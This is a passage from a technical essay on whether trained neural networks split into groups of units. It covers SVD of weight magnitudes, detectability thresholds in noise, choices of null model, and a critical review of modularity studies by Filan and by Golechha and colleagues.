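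SVD of |W| is vulnerable to the first of these. It largely avoids the other two because it computes one set of factors for the whole layer, uses them only to sort the units, and leaves the units unchanged.

*Visualizing Weights* took the idea from earlier work on unit activity, where researchers still use it. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies a version of NMF to activity in large language models. The resulting factors describe how units activate together on real text, so finding them requires data, and they don't directly show which units connect to which.

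### Keeping the signs

SVD of W itself finds directions of activity rather than groups of units, and it missed the groups in the earlier example with one inhibitory connection in each group. But it shows that A and B can send P and Q two independent signals, one that moves P and Q together and one that moves them apart. If B inhibited both P and Q, only one signal, the difference between A and B, could pass, although |W| would be the same.

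So we can't tell from |W| how many separate signals pass between two groups, or which activity cancels out. Signed SVD generally doesn't identify which units belong together, because a direction usually gives every unit some score, so each unit usually takes part in many directions.

*Singular Value Representation* (Meller and Berkouk, 2023) builds a graph from such directions. Each singular value and its two singular vectors form a "spectral neuron". The strength of an edge between spectral neurons in successive layers is the squared dot product of the first one's output vector and the second one's input vector, which measures how closely the two vectors align. For two random directions in a space of n units, the expected squared dot product is 1/n, which gives a baseline. Meller and Berkouk draw only the edges whose strength exceeds a threshold based on the full distribution of squared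 dot products between random directions.

A small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with 40 units in each hidden layer, had a sharp block structure. The strongest spectral neurons in one layer connected to the strongest in the next, and the rest looked random. Removing the rest changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. In a similar experiment on images of clothing, the size of the strong block hardly grew as the number of units increased.

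These blocks separate directions that the network uses from directions that it doesn't. They aren't modules, since a network with a single undivided computation could have them too. Unlike |W| for one pair of layers, the method does offer a way to follow a signal through several layers. In VGG image classifiers, for instance, Meller and Berkouk found one dominant connection running through many deep layers. They leave out the activation functions to do this, and they call it surprising that the graph still shows meaningful structure.

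The strongest direction isn't always the most informative. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, Davis Brown found that the top direction was systematically harder to interpret than the others and tended to respond to fur or hair, which many classes share. This resembles the uninformative leading factor of uncentred |W|, although the Perron–Frobenius theorem doesn't apply to signed weights.

### Singular directions in transformers

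Signed SVD is a natural choice for matrices that read from or write to a transformer's residual stream, because rotating the stream leaves the singular values unchanged and rotates the singular vectors with it. Before Franco and Crovella's *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), researchers had found interpretable directions in several kinds of transformer matrices, but not in the query-key matrix, which determines how strongly an attention head links one word to another.

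Franco and Crovella decomposed the query-key matrices of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, and ran the model on 256 unfinished sentences of one type. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. For a given pair of words, each of an attention head's 64 directions adds a separate term to the attention score. Usually 20 or fewer of these terms, and often only two or three, accounted for the score. Those terms varied with the input, so decomposing the weights gave the list of directions but didn't show which ones the model was using.

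*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) extended this to all the attention and fully connected blocks of the same model. Each direction was given a scaling factor between 0 and 1, and the factors were trained to turn off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On the Mary-and-John task, about 9% of the directions remained, and accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model.

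Ahmad and colleagues report similar success on two other tasks after removing over 95% of directions. The exact-match score of 0.86 for choosing the right pronoun supports this, but the score for predicting a larger number was only 0.33, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the impact as minimal.

They also examined one attention head in detail. Its strongest direction responds to the first word of the text. Its seventh separates people's names from actions, with average scores of 3.5 and −4.4, and its twenty-eighth picks out names in general. The task therefore needed some weaker directions, and keeping the strongest reproduced the model's predictions less well than keeping those selected in training. A map of the two leading factors would have missed both directions that respond to names.

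Ahmad and colleagues conclude that transformer computations are "not strictly modular" but distributed over overlapping directions. This conclusion isn't evidence against groups of units in |W|, because singular vectors of signed weights are usually spread over many units, and several functions can share one attention head whether or not the units elsewhere in the network divide into groups.

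## When could the pattern be noise?

SVD returns a ranked list of factors for any matrix, even one full of random numbers, and k-means with two centres always returns two groups. So before we interpret a factor of |W|, we need to know what the method produces when the weights have no organisation.

### A table of random weights

Suppose every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The magnitudes of the weights then have a mean of σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ. Their mean square is still σ², so their variance is σ² − (2/π)σ² ≈ 0.36σ² and their standard deviation, s, is about 0.60σ.

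So |W| is the sum of two tables, one with 0.80σ in every entry and one containing noise with average zero and spread s. If |W| has m rows and n columns:

- The constant table has a single factor, with singular value 0.80σ√(mn). For a 64-by-64 table this is 0.80σ × 64 ≈ 51σ.
- The noise has many factors, the strongest of which is close to s(√m + √n). Multiplying the noise by a fixed vector of length one gives a result of length about s√m, and choosing the vector to make the result as long as possible adds about s√n. For a 64-by-64 table this gives 0.60σ × 16 ≈ 9.6σ.

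Adding the two tables barely changes these values. The leading factor is more than five times as strong as the next one and accounts for about 65% of the sum of squares, even though the table has no organisation. The leading factor's scores are all near 0.125 and differ by only about 10% between units. Uniformly distributed weights give similar results, with a leading singular value of about 55σ and all others below about 8σ.

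A table whose entries are all positive always has a dominant leading factor, so that factor is not evidence of groups. Subtracting the overall average removes it. The largest remaining factor is just below 9.6σ, and the strongest ones are spaced only a few tenths of σ apart. A real pattern has to produce a factor clearly larger than these.

### How different must two groups be?

Now hide two groups of equal size in each layer. Let the mean magnitude be higher by δ inside matching groups than across them. Relative to the overall average, each entry is then δ/2 higher or δ/2 lower, apart from noise. This pattern is a single factor with strength

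θ = (δ/2)√(mn)

It might seem that θ has to exceed the strongest noise factor, but a weaker pattern can stand out because noise adds to its singular value. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, worked out exactly when this happens as the table becomes very large. For noise of spread s, the pattern stands out if θ > s(mn)^¼, and its singular value is then

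√((θ² + s²m)(θ² + s²n)) / θ

Below the threshold, the singular value disappears among those of the noise, and the singular vectors contain essentially no information about the groups. Substituting (δ/2)√(mn) for θ gives the smallest detectable difference:

δ > 2s/(mn)^¼

For a 64-by-64 table, (mn)^¼ = 8, so δ must exceed about 0.15σ, which is 19% of the mean magnitude.

The same theorem gives the overlap between the true grouping and the singular vector that SVD finds. In a square table, the square of this overlap is 1 − s²n/θ². If the error is spread over the units like Gaussian noise, we can estimate how many of a layer's 64 units end up on the wrong side of zero:

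| Difference δ | Share of mean magnitude | Singular value | Units on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15σ | 19% | 9.6σ | about 32, as by chance |
| 0.20σ | 25% | 10.0σ | about 12 |
| 0.30σ | 38% | 12.0σ | about 3 |
| 0.40σ | 50% | 14.6σ | fewer than 1 |

Larger tables make smaller differences detectable. With 256 rows and 480 columns, the threshold falls to about 8% of the mean magnitude. Small groups are much harder to find. If only 8 units in each layer of the 64-by-64 table form a group, the connections between them must be about 86% stronger than the rest for SVD to detect the group. SVD could therefore easily miss a small family such as the curve detectors while finding a weak division of the whole layer.

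Groups can also be detectable when they are barely separate. At the 19% threshold, about 45% of each group's connection strength still goes to the other group, which gives an n-cut of 0.91, compared with 1 for no structure. Being distinguishable from noise is therefore a much weaker requirement than the "relatively small weights" between subgraphs that *Branch Specialization* proposed.

These numbers assume that the entries are independent and equally noisy. The worked example in the theorem's paper also assumes Gaussian noise, but the noise in magnitudes is skewed. The skew matters little in large tables, because the general theorem depends on the noise only through its singular values, which are nearly the same for most kinds of independent noise with equal spread.

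Extreme values are a bigger problem, because the largest singular value of a table is at least as large as its largest entry. A single weight of 12σ therefore gives the centred table a factor stronger than anything in Gaussian noise. Training also adjusts weights together, so they aren't independent. The thresholds are best treated as a rough guide to how large an effect must be, and the actual test should be a comparison with shuffled weights.

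### Variable weights make groups harder to find

In many networks, chance also determines which connections exist, which adds more noise. In *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025) studied networks with two groups of equal size, where both the connections and their weights were random. They derived how different the groups must be for the leading eigenvector of the matrix used in modularity maximisation to reflect them.

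Suppose first that the groups differ only in which edges exist. If nodes have K edges on average, the mean number of edges inside a node's group must exceed the mean number across groups by more than

√(K⟨w²⟩) / ⟨w⟩

where ⟨w⟩ is the average weight and ⟨w²⟩ the average squared weight. When all the weights are equal, this is √K. Exponentially distributed weights, which include many small values and a few large ones, raise it by a factor of √2. With K = 128, the value in the simulations, the required difference rises from 11.3 edges to 16. These weights contain no information about the groups, so including them only makes detection worse, and an analyst would do better to ignore them.

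Radicchi and colleagues also considered groups that differ only in their average weights. Exponential weights again raise the threshold by a factor of about √2 when nodes have many edges.

In a dense layer of a neural network, as in the random networks, the signal is the difference in mean magnitude and the noise is the variation around those means. The factor of √2 doesn't carry over, because the total strength of a node's edges in the random networks varies partly with the number of edges. Every unit in a dense layer has the same number of connections, so only the variation in their sizes matters. If all connections inside groups had one magnitude and all connections across groups had another, the layer would have no noise and any difference between the two magnitudes would be detectable.

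A more useful comparison for a dense layer is between exponential magnitudes and the magnitudes of Gaussian weights. The spread of an exponential distribution equals its mean, while the spread of Gaussian weight magnitudes is about 76% of their mean. Assuming exponential rather than Gaussian magnitudes would therefore raise the threshold for the 64-by-64 table from 19% to 25% of the mean.

Ignoring the weights isn't an option in a dense layer either, because every pair of units is connected and only the weights distinguish the connections. It is possible in a *pruned* network, in which training has removed most of the connections. Radicchi and colleagues suggest that taking logarithms might help by shrinking very large weights, but they leave this to future work. For dense Gaussian weights, logarithms would raise the threshold for the 64-by-64 table to about 28%, because they exaggerate the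 differences between weights close to zero.

A better algorithm may not help below the threshold. In networks without weights, no method can detect groups below the spectral threshold, and Radicchi and colleagues believe, but haven't proved, that the same is true with weights. Their derivation covers only two groups of equal size, although the weight distributions ranked in the same order in simulations with up to 16 groups.

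### Unequal strengths can look like groups

The earlier colour table showed that units that differ only in strength can look like groups. Such a pattern can be much stronger than noise. Suppose half the units in each of two 64-unit layers have a strength factor of 1.5 and the other half have 0.5. Let each weight be Gaussian, with a spread of σ times the factors of the two units it joins. Some units then have larger weights than others, but no unit connects preferentially to particular units in the other layer.

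Subtracting the overall average from |W| leaves two factors with strengths of about 33σ and 20σ. If we first shuffle all the weights, which evens out the units' strengths, the strongest factor left is only about 15σ. The pattern would easily pass a comparison with shuffled weights, even though there are no groups.

Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, show how badly this can distort the results of a related method. In a *blockmodel*, the chance of an edge depends only on the groups of the two nodes, and the method finds the groups that fit the network best. When they applied it to the earlier network of weblogs, whose two communities are liberals and conservatives, it also separated blogs with many links from blogs with few. The groups' agreement with the blogs' actual politics was 0.0001, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It rose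 to 0.72 after Karrer and Newman allowed each node its own expected number of links.

In a test on artificial networks, each of 1,000 nodes had an expected 10 or 30 edges, regardless of its group. When half of the edges followed the groups and half were random, the corrected model scored above 0.7. The uncorrected model failed to find the groups, even when it started from the correct division. Two well-connected nodes are likely to share an edge because both have many, and dividing the nodes into those with many edges and those with few explained more of the edges than the real groups did.

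The remedy for |W| is to subtract from each entry the value expected from its two units' total strengths, as modularity maximisation does. In the 64-by-64 example, this leaves only noise. Real groups remain after the subtraction, even when they differ in strength. In the earlier four-by-four table, where the strengths were 0.9 and 0.5 inside the two groups and 0.05 between them, the subtraction leaves about 0.30 inside both groups and −0.30 between them.

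Dividing by total strengths also helps, but very unequal strengths can still cause errors. Li and colleagues' bound on the number of misplaced nodes still depends on how far the weakest node's connectivity falls below the strongest's.

### Which random network is the right comparison?

Null models differ in which properties of the weights they keep, and this determines what a difference from the null model means.

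| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | The architecture and the starting distribution of weights | Training changed the result, perhaps only by changing the sizes of the weights |
| Shuffle all weights in a layer | The sizes of the weights | Their arrangement matters, perhaps only because some units are stronger |
| Shuffle only non-zero weights | The sizes and which connections exist | The sizes of the remaining connections have a non-random arrangement |
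| Shuffle but keep unit strengths | The sizes and each unit's total strength | Some units have preferred partners |

*Fresh initialisation* is the weakest comparison, because training changes the distribution of the weights as well as their arrangement. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the work by Filan and colleagues, measured the n-cut for four clusters in small networks that classify handwritten digits. It was between 2.3 and 2.45 at initialisation and averaged 2.00 after training and pruning, but shuffling the trained weights gave 2.04. Nearly all of the apparent gain in modularity came from having a few large weights and many zeros, regardless of their arrangement.

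Shuffling all the weights shows how much modular structure could appear by chance. In convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues shuffle the connection strengths between channels, which is equivalent to moving each grid of weights intact to a new pair of channels. The number of shuffles limits the strength of the evidence. If a network is more modular than all 50 of its shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, however large the difference.

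A shuffled network isn't always a neutral baseline. In digit classifiers that Filan and colleagues pruned and trained with a penalty on the total size of the weights, the average n-cut for 12 clusters was 10.06, while the shuffled versions averaged 2.72, which made them look far more modular than the real networks. A likely reason is that scattering a few substantial weights at random leaves small fragments almost disconnected from the rest, and separating them adds very little to the n-cut. Plain SVD of |W| is less affected by this, because a weakly connected fragment has a small singular value.

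*Shuffling only the non-zero weights* makes sense for pruned networks, but in a layer with no zeros it is the same as shuffling everything. Digit classifiers shuffled this way looked more modular than fully shuffled ones, which suggests that the pattern of surviving connections was already somewhat modular. A network could therefore fail this test because its organisation lies in which connections remain rather than in their sizes.

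*Keeping each unit's total strength* is the best match for |W|, since unequal strengths can imitate groups. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* (Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this for brain networks. The algorithm first rewires the edges at random, keeping each node's number of edges. It then repeatedly picks two weights and swaps them if this brings the nodes' total strengths closer to the original values. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some swaps that make the match worse, but less often as it proceeds. Across four brain networks, the rank correlation between original and final strengths averaged at least 0.996.

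A dense layer has no missing connections to rewire, so only the swapping step applies. The version for directed networks matches incoming and outgoing strengths separately, which is necessary for |W| because its row sums and column sums belong to different layers.

Milisav and colleagues also found that the choice of null model can change a conclusion. They tested whether highly connected brain regions have unusually strong connections to one another. In one of their two datasets, only the new method gave a significant result. An older algorithm that also tries to preserve strengths gave none in either dataset.

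A null model that keeps more properties of the network isn't necessarily a stricter test. For 36 of 37 networks from outside neuroscience, randomised versions that kept total strengths were less modular than versions that kept only the number of edges, so the real networks would look more modular when compared with the first kind. This may not hold for |W|, which is fully dense, because none of those networks was.

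Under any null model, the random tables have to go through the same centring, scaling and clustering as the real one. A test of a claim about two groups should compare the strength of the factor that separates them with that of the corresponding factor in the random tables. Without centring, this is often the second factor.

### Naming an axis after seeing it

Even when a factor is clearly not noise, its name can be wrong. People named the axes in *Branch Specialization* after looking at the maps. First-layer filters differ in many ways, such as colour, frequency, orientation, size and brightness, so someone searching for a name has many chances to find a match.

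Suppose a factor gives random scores to 64 units, and we compare it with 20 unrelated properties. There is about a 60% chance that at least one property has a correlation with the factor stronger than 0.25 in either direction. Testing two factors in each of two layers gives four times as many chances for such a correlation to appear.

Chance is unlikely to explain the colour axis. The maps for two networks visibly separate colour features from Gabor filters, and a correlation of 0.25 wouldn't do that. Colour was also the obvious candidate before anyone decomposed the weights, because AlexNet's branches divide that way. A more serious alternative than chance is that colour and black-and-white units differ in overall strength. The frequency axis is more doubtful because there was no comparable prediction for it.

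A blind test would remove the problem:

1. Before decomposing anything, measure each unit's colour sensitivity, preferred frequency and other properties. For the first layer, the filters are enough. For the second, one can measure how much a unit's response changes when a test image loses its colour.
2. Write down which property should match which factor, and fix the choices about centring and scaling.
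3. Put the rows and columns of |W| in random order and give the table to someone who hasn't seen the units' images. That person decomposes it and records every unit's scores and group.
4. Restore the order and find the largest correlation between any factor and any property on the list.
5. Do the same for 1,000 shuffles that keep unit strengths, again taking the largest correlation each time. This allows for the number of names one could have chosen.
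6. Repeat the test on networks trained from new random starting weights.

Even a small layer can give strong evidence against noise if the labels are fixed in advance. Suppose 24 of 64 units are colour detectors. The 24 units with the highest scores on a random factor would include 9 colour detectors on average, and the chance of their including 18 or more is about two in a million.

One could also test the naming. A first group of people would see several maps with the real images of the units, some based on the real weights and some on shuffled weights, and would name the axes without knowing which maps were real. A second group would then use those names to place units that the first group never saw. If the names for shuffled maps predict positions as well as the names for real ones, the names aren't evidence of organisation in the weights.

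## Do trained networks contain such groups beyond chance?

The two main tests of whether trained weights form groups use graph clustering instead of plain SVD of |W|. Filan and colleagues clustered whole networks and found that many are more modular than shuffled copies of themselves. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) clustered the weights of single layers, using an algorithm much closer to the SVD method, and described the groups they found as "highly enmeshed". These results are compatible, because a difference from chance can be statistically clear but small.

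### Whole networks and their shuffles

Filan and colleagues build one graph of absolute weights for the whole network. The graph includes the input pixels and the outputs for fully connected networks, but only the hidden channels for convolutional networks. Spectral clustering divides the graph into 12 groups, and the n-cut of that division is the network's score.

Dividing an n-cut for 12 groups by 12 gives the average fraction of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. This is roughly the share of all connection strength that crosses between groups.

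Their first networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and classified small greyscale images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They trained five networks in each setting, then pruned them until 90% of the weights were zero. Some of the networks also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. The pruned digit classifiers with dropout had an average n-cut of 8.35, compared with 9.25 for their shuffles, and each of the five was more modular than all 50 of its own shuffles.

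Filan and colleagues also tested six ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained, each against 100 shuffles. All six were significantly more modular than their shuffles. The table shows three of them next to the digit classifiers:

| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Share crossing | Share crossing in shuffles | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned digit classifiers with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% | about 23 |
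| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% | about 22 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4% | 34.9% | about 60 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 24.2% | 24.5% | about 5 |

ResNet-50 has the clearest result in the table but one of the smallest effects. Shuffled versions of the network all have nearly the same n-cut, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so a difference of half a percentage point is far outside their range. This is strong evidence that the weights aren't arranged at random, but the network is hardly any more modular than its shuffled versions.

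The effect is larger in the digit classifiers, but 70% of their connection strength is still between different groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports similar results for four groups and calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Inception-V3 looks very modular by comparison, and Filan and colleagues think its modular architecture is the likely reason. The shuffled networks support this explanation, since they have the same architecture and are almost as modular as the trained one. Nearly all of the modularity that the n-cut measures in Inception-V3 therefore comes from the architecture its designers chose.

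Shuffling also evens out the units' total strengths, so part of each gap could come from some units having larger weights than others. Each ImageNet result comes from a single trained network, so it doesn't show how much the gap would vary with retraining.

### Networks that are no more modular than their shuffles

Filan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the one in *Branch Specialization*. They trained 20 small convolutional networks, each with three layers of 64 channels, on digits or clothing, half with dropout and half with no regularisation. Each network's graph contains only two tables of weights, both 64 by 64, the size of the table that Voss and colleagues decomposed. Three of the 20 networks were more modular than all their shuffles before pruning, and none were after it. The unregularised digit networks averaged 10.69 before pruning and 10.46 after it, while their shuffles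 averaged 10.67 and 10.03.

This counts against the idea that any two adjacent layers contain groups. But the images were greyscale, so these networks had no colour to separate from black and white, and the images were much easier to classify than ImageNet photographs.

Penalties on the weights had inconsistent effects. The small convolutional networks for digits trained with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, had an n-cut of 10.31 before pruning, while their shuffles had 5.30. The shuffles probably have such a low n-cut because they contain nearly disconnected fragments, as with the L1-trained digit classifiers described earlier.

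An L2 penalty, which acts on the sum of the squared weights, had one of the largest effects in the study. Before pruning, it lowered the n-cut of the same kind of network to 8.05, compared with 10.25 for its shuffles. After pruning, however, the networks were less modular than their shuffles, with an n-cut of 10.75 compared with 9.76.

In fully connected networks, the L2 penalty sometimes produced an n-cut near zero, because a few units had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. This is a reasonable way to avoid a meaningless score, but it means the L2 results for fully connected networks come from a selected sample.

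On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained a version of VGG-16 with five combinations of dropout and penalties. Before pruning, only one of the 25 networks was more modular than all its shuffles. After pruning, the five trained with dropout alone averaged 6.34, against 7.98 for their shuffles, and all passed this test. Four of the five trained with both dropout and an L2 penalty also passed.

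Dropout made a similar difference in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, for fully connected networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Without dropout, five of ten pruned networks were less modular than all 320 of their shuffles, whereas with dropout, nine of ten were more modular than all of theirs. This is surprising because dropout should spread each unit's weights over many other units.

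Whether a network has groups beyond chance depends heavily on how it was trained. The ImageNet classifiers had them without pruning, but not every trained network does.

### Parallel groups or stages of processing?

The effect disappeared when Filan and colleagues divided the networks into two groups instead of 12. They compared 40 pruned fully connected networks with 320 shuffles each, and none was more modular than all its shuffles. The n-cuts averaged between 0.31 and 0.33 for both the trained networks and the shuffles. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, most of the networks were more modular than all their shuffles. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of groups that isn't too small, but they don't explain why two groups is an exception.

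Depth is a likely explanation. These networks have 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 units and 10 outputs. Suppose that all connections are equally strong, and divide the network just after the first hidden layer. The division cuts 256 × 256 = 65,536 connections, and the two sides have volumes of 466,944 and 332,800, so the n-cut is

65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 ≈ 0.34

Filan and colleagues measured something close to this. Shuffling the weights within each layer doesn't change the total strength between any two layers, so a cut between layers has the same n-cut in the trained network and in every shuffle. If spectral clustering returns that cut, the comparison can't detect groups within the layers, however distinct they are.

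When there are 12 groups, many of the boundaries between them can also simply separate earlier layers from later ones. If a chain of 48 layers has the same total strength between each pair of neighbours, cutting it into 12 runs of four layers gives an n-cut of about 2.8, even if the weights within each layer are uniform. The n-cuts of ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 are in the same range, so their low values aren't evidence of parallel groups. Only the gap between a network and its shuffles reflects how weights are arranged within layers, and in these two networks the gap is half a percentage point or less.

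A division of just two adjacent layers can't exploit depth, so the failure with two groups is not evidence against a division into colour and black-and-white units. The failure does show that a test of that division should use one pair of layers at a time.

### What makes the groups appear?

To test whether gradient descent produces groups even when a network learns nothing, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks couldn't learn the labels, and their accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%. Before pruning, their n-cuts were no lower than at initialisation, even after 1,000 passes through the data. After pruning, the n-cuts were about 9.3, the same as for shuffled versions of the same networks.

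When trained for longer on only 3,000 random images, the networks without dropout memorised every label. After pruning, they averaged 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles, and each of the ten was more modular than all of its shuffles. With dropout, accuracy averaged only 21%, and six of the ten networks were more modular than all of their shuffles. Filan and colleagues conclude that modularity is a by-product of learning or memorisation.

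This also limits what we can infer from a significant n-cut. Networks that memorised a dataset of random pixels and random labels were about as modular as those trained without dropout to recognise digits (8.75 and 8.88), even though the random dataset has no colours, curves or subtasks to separate. A network can therefore have more group structure than expected by chance without its groups corresponding to any meaningful kind of feature.

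Another experiment used images of two digits side by side. In one version, both halves showed the same digit, which was also the label. In the other, the digits were random, and the label was the last digit of their sum. The sum task encourages separate processing, because a network can recognise each half on its own and combine the results at the end.

The pruned networks for the sum task had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, a gap of 0.72. The gap was much smaller for the matching digits, at 0.12 (8.92 against 9.04). With clothing instead of digits, the gaps for the two tasks were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.35. The convolutional version put the two images in separate input channels. Before pruning, four of its ten networks for the sum task were more modular than all their shuffles, compared with none of the ten for matching images. After pruning, no network of either kind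 was more modular than all its shuffles.

These results give some support to the idea that parallel computation produces groups. However, the two computations also use different inputs, as in the two-adder experiment by Csordás and colleagues, so the groups may reflect where the data enters the network.

Mixed datasets are a better analogy for colour and black-and-white features, because the same inputs carry both kinds of data. Filan and colleagues combined digits with images of vertical lines, whose labels were the number of lines. If different parts of a network handle different kinds of image, the networks for the mixed data should be more modular than those for either dataset alone. Instead, they were in between:

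| Training data | n-cut after pruning, without dropout |
|---|---|
| Digits only | 8.88 |
| Lines only | 7.36 |
| Both, sharing all ten labels | 7.96 |
| Both, with five labels each | 8.26 |

This is evidence against the simple explanation that variety in the data creates groups. It isn't decisive, because the line images are artificial and each contains only one kind of content, whereas a photograph contains colours and edges together.

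Whether the task has reusable intermediate results may matter more. In another experiment, the networks received two numbers, x and y, and computed 512 polynomials built from the same few terms, such as x² and xy². After pruning, with no other regularisation, these networks had an n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffles. This gap of about 1.3 is larger than the 0.9 for the pruned digit classifiers trained with dropout.

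Some of the structure may also predate learning. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) tracked how task-related groups form early in a language model's training. It concludes that the architecture and the input statistics largely shape these groups in advance, and that training then amplifies them. These are functional groups, so the finding may not apply to groups in the weights.

Filan and colleagues also found that networks can be far more modular than ordinary training makes them. Before training, they gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, then multiplied the weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and those between units with different tags by 0.6. They then trained and pruned the networks as usual. The digit classifiers reached an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffled versions, with no loss of accuracy. About 48% of the connection strength crossed between groups,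 compared with 74% in the ordinary pruned networks without dropout. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't strongly favour separate groups, even when they don't reduce accuracy.

The same approach with weaker tagging barely affected the small convolutional networks. They were about one percentage point more modular than their shuffled versions before pruning, and less modular than them after pruning.

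### Clustering one layer at a time

Golechha and colleagues asked a more demanding question, whether the groups are separate enough to study in isolation. Their algorithm is nearly the same as Dhillon's. It normalises a table of similarities between the units of two adjacent layers, applies SVD, keeps k factors and runs k-means on the scores. The similarities can be computed from the weights or from how similarly the weights change during training.

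Golechha and colleagues, unlike Dhillon, run k-means on each layer separately, and their algorithm has no step for matching groups across layers. They also don't mention removing the signs of the weights, although their normalisation takes square roots of row and column totals, which only makes sense if the totals are positive.

They then measure the clusterability of the division:

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs in the same group) / (sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

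C is 1 if no connections cross between groups. Because it squares the weights, it makes a network look more modular than the n-cut does. In the earlier table with strengths of 0.9 inside matching groups and 0.1 across them, 90% of the connection strength is inside the groups, but C is 0.99.

For a small CIFAR-10 classifier, C was about 0.6 with two groups and fell as the number of groups rose. Golechha and colleagues take the chance level for k groups to be 1/k, which is 0.5 here. If the two groups are the same size, C = 0.6 means that connections within groups are typically √(0.6/0.4) ≈ 1.22 times as strong as connections between them. About 45% of the total connection strength is then between groups, which gives an n-cut of 0.9. An evenly connected pair of layers has an n-cut of 1.

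Even this small difference may not be real, because 1/k is too low a baseline. It applies to equal groups, but k-means can return unequal ones. If k-means puts 72% of the units in each layer into one group and 28% into the other, then C = 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60 even when every weight in the table is the same.

The algorithm also looks for the division that best fits the table, so it will find some pattern in noise. Hidden layers in the CIFAR-10 network have 64 units, and the strongest noise factor in a centred 64-by-64 table of Gaussian magnitudes has a strength of about 9.6σ. If we divide the units of both layers by the signs of their scores in this factor, the total magnitude inside groups exceeds the total across by roughly

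9.6σ × 64 × 2/π ≈ 390σ

This is 12% of the total magnitude in the table. The factor 2/π appears because dividing the units into two groups discards the size of each unit's score. Squaring the weights raises the difference to about 21%, which gives C ≈ (1 + 0.21)/2 ≈ 0.6. A layer of that size with random weights could therefore score as high as the trained network did. This estimate is rough, and Golechha and colleagues don't report a comparison with shuffled weights that would replace it.

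They also measured Pythia-70m, a small language model:

| Number of groups | 1/k | C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 |

The fully connected layers of Pythia-70m have tables of 512 by 2,048 weights. Noise is easier to average out in a table this large, so the same estimate gives a C of only about 0.53 for two groups. The measured 0.60 therefore needs another explanation, such as unequal group sizes or a real but weak division.

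The scores below 1/k point to a problem with matching. Suppose we number the four groups in each layer and pair 1 with 1, 2 with 2, and so on. Shifting one layer's numbers by one, two or three places gives three more pairings. Together, the four pairings cover every block of the table exactly once, so their C values add up to 1 and the best must be at least 0.25. A score of 0.240 means the pairing used wasn't the best one, so we can't use the results for four or more groups to rule out modular structure.

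Still, if two adjacent layers consisted of two nearly separate subgraphs, an algorithm of this kind should find them and give a C near 1 with two groups, and neither network came close. This fits the whole-network results, where the share of strength crossing between groups was typically only a few percentage points lower in trained networks than in their shuffles. Such groups are much less separate than the subgraphs that *Branch Specialization* proposed, which have "relatively small weights" between them.

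### Training networks to have separate groups

Golechha and colleagues then rewarded networks for a high C during training. They split the units of each chosen layer arbitrarily into four equal groups, because starting from groups found by clustering gave no lasting benefit. Two rounds of fine-tuning raised the C of Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 solved the task completely with fully separate groups.

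Researchers tested whether the groups specialised by switching off one group at a time, to see whether it was necessary for a task, and then all groups but one, to see whether the remaining group was sufficient. In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. However, arbitrary groups in a network trained without the reward also specialised in certain classes. In a version of Google's Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised by type of question, with or without the reward. The model with separate groups also performed worse.

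The GPT-2 results are harder to use because the same chart is read in opposite ways in the main text and an appendix. According to the main text, most examples could be solved by only one or two groups of the separated model, but according to the appendix, three of the four groups could each handle many examples alone.

Separation did have one clear benefit in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Golechha and colleagues removed connections one by one, as long as the network could still recognise a given class, and counted the parameters in the remaining circuit. These circuits were 61% larger on average in the networks trained without the reward.

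They argue that this can't simply be because the reward removes connections between groups, since they count only 1,024 of these among the network's 271,424 parameters. But 1,024 is the number of connections inside four equal groups in a 64-by-64 layer, and 3,072 run between them. Even 3,072 is only about 1% of the parameters, so their argument holds if they rewarded separation in only one or two such layers.

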